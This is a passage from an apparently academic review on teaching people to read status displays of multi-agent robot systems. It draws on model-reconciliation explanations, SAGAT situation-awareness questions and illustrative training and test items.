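Feedback requires a right answer to compare with, and a simulator can supply one. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people tell a simulated swarm to change its formation, and compared the timing of each command with the calculated best time, which is not always the earliest because of neglect benevolence. People learned to give commands close to the best time. They also performed better when displays made it easy to see the quantities on which the robots were converging. The same method would work for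 a dashboard, since the MOSAIC simulator records which tasks each agent had to do and which it did.

Research on AI agents has focused more on interfaces than on lessons like these. The video in the ParallelPilot experiment is similar to such a lesson, but its effect can't be separated from the display's.

### Choosing the facts to teach

A complete account of a system's rules would be too long for most readers. Model reconciliation, a method from research on automated planning, offers a way to choose among them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the case in which a robot's plan is the best one according to its own model of the task, but looks wrong to a person whose model is different. They define an explanation as a set of true corrections to the person's model, and look for the smallest set after which the plan also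 appears best to the person:

C(π\*, M̂) = min C(π, M̂), over all plans π

Here π\* is the robot's plan, M̂ is the person's model after the corrections, and C is the cost of a plan under that model.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot tuck its arm, move and put down a block, and wonders why it tucked its arm. Telling the person that the robot must tuck its arm before moving is enough to explain that step.

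*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) states the method more generally, so that the person and the system need only agree on some chosen property of a decision. For a status display, that property could be the reading. The task is then to find the smallest set of true facts that leads a person to read the display as someone who knows the rules would. With the NASA errors, a trainer could do this by hand:

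| Fact added to the reader's beliefs | P7 and P9: "Is navigation done?" | P4: "Is science done?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| The base station has a faster processor | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| Science is optional | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| The base station does not have to navigate | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) |
| Each robot's science counts separately | No (wrong) | No (right) |

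The answers in the table are predictions based on what the three participants said, not results. If the predictions are right, each error would have taken one sentence to correct, and a lesson for all readers would need both sentences.

The smallest set of facts can stop being enough when the person learns more about the robot. Suppose the person watching Fetch later learns that the robot must also lower its torso before moving, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm does this. The plan looks wrong again because it seems to leave out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a lasting explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, the lasting explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. In test problems about stacking blocks, where the two models differed in ten ways, the smallest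 explanations had two or three facts and the lasting ones had three to five.

P4's case has the same weakness. A trainer could correct P4's answer for that one run by pointing out that Agent 5 had not finished, but P4 would learn nothing about the next run. The rule that each robot's science counts separately would apply to other runs, but P4 might later find out that Agent 4 had analyzed Agent 5's data and take this as a sign that the robots work in tandem after all. A more durable lesson would add that robots lend each other computing time and that a robot can fail even with help.

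Several explanations can be equally short. "The base station does not have to navigate" and "Only robots have to navigate" both correct P7 and P9's answer, but the second also covers any base station that joins the team later. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that people value such equivalent explanations differently, so a trainer should try out the wording.

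In a later paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people. They first asked 22 participants to explain a robot's route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Participants told only to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly listed every difference between the maps. Those also told to use as little information as possible mostly found the smallest sufficient set. Experts writing a lesson for newcomers may likewise include everything they know unless someone limits the length.

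Another 27 participants judged whether a robot's routes were the best possible, and could ask for corrections to their own map. Most who asked then judged the routes correctly. But the corrections were about blocked passages, which may be easier to understand than a rule with an exception.

The method also depends on knowing what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume the robot has this information and note that in practice it would have to learn it. They also assume that people reason as well as the planner does. But most of the people who had learned how the control panel worked still switched accumulators when the weapon was broken. A trainer therefore has to test readers before the lesson, to find out what they believe, and again afterwards.

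### Questions that expose a wrong rule

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation, then compares the answers with the simulator's records. The questions cover Endsley's three levels. For MOSAIC they might be:

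- Perception: How many of the base station's squares are filled?
- Comprehension: Does any agent still have navigation work to do?
- Projection: Will the base station's squares fill later in the run?

P7 and P9 would probably have answered the first question correctly and the second wrongly. SAGAT also partly tests memory, because it blanks the screen. To test only whether people understand the marks, an experimenter can pause the run and leave the display visible.

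Testers cannot tell from an answer alone which rule the reader used. Two readers may both say that navigation is unfinished, one because of the base station and the other because they misread a square in a rover's row. Asking readers to think aloud can distinguish these cases and can also uncover a wrong rule behind a right answer. P4, for example, would have reached the right answer by the same reasoning in any run where all the eligible robots finished. When there are too many readers to interview, testers can ask for a one-line reason after each answer.

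The choice of displays matters as much as the questions. Suppose a test asks whether all the required or eligible agents have finished, and includes these four cases:

| Display | Right answer | Reader who expects every shape to be filled | Reader who takes one success as proof of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: nine robots finished, base station empty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Navigation: eight robots finished, one stopped halfway, base station empty | No | No | Yes |
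| Science: one of four eligible robots finished | No | No | Yes |
| Science: all four eligible robots finished | Yes | No | Yes |

A reader who follows either wrong rule gets two out of four, no better than guessing. But a reader who expects every shape to be filled would get full marks on a test that used only the second and third displays, and a reader who generalizes from one success would do so on a test that used only the first and last. Asking people to name the agents that still have work to do would make guessing harder. It would also avoid words such as "required" or "eligible", which remind people that some agents are exempt.

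Readers' ratings of their own effort or confidence are much easier to collect than answers to comprehension questions, but can't replace them. All 12 NASA participants said the main part of the display took little or very little effort to understand, including the three who misread it. Bae and colleagues asked people how confident they were after each scenario, but do not report whether people who answered wrongly were less confident.

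Kulesza and colleagues compared confidence with understanding. After the tutorial, people who had not learned how the radio program worked rated their confidence in their account of it at 4.5 out of 7, and those who had learned it gave 5.6. Five days later, the first group's rating had risen to 5.25 and the second group's had fallen to 5.3. Confidence alone would have suggested that the first group had caught up, but its test scores were still well below the second group's.

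### A training item and a test item for each error

These items are illustrations, and nobody has yet tried them on readers. In the training items, readers answer before they are given the rule, so that those who believe the wrong rule see it give a wrong answer.

| | The base station's empty squares | One robot's finished chain |
|---|---|---|
| Training item | Show nine robots with full navigation rows and the base station with an empty one. Ask which agents still have navigation to do. | Show Agent 3's full science row and hide the others. Ask whether Agent 5 has finished, then reveal its row, with the last triangle empty. |
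| Feedback | "None. Only robots have to navigate, so the base station's squares always stay empty." | "Each robot's science counts separately. A robot can fail even when others have helped it." |
| Test item | Show the base station's empty row and a rover with two of its three squares filled. Ask which agents still have navigation to do. | Show Agent 6's full science row and hide Agent 1's. Ask whether Agent 1 has finished: yes, no or can't tell. |
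| Right answer | The rover only | Can't tell |

A trainer could give the test items a week after the lesson, as Kieras and Bovair did with their last test, to see whether readers remember the rules. The second test item also needs to be paired with a question that has a definite answer, because someone could pass it by answering "can't tell" to everything. If Agent 6's last triangle is filled, a good question is whether Agent 6 collected its data. The answer is yes, because the tasks within a chain depend on one another, even though the chains of different robots are separate.
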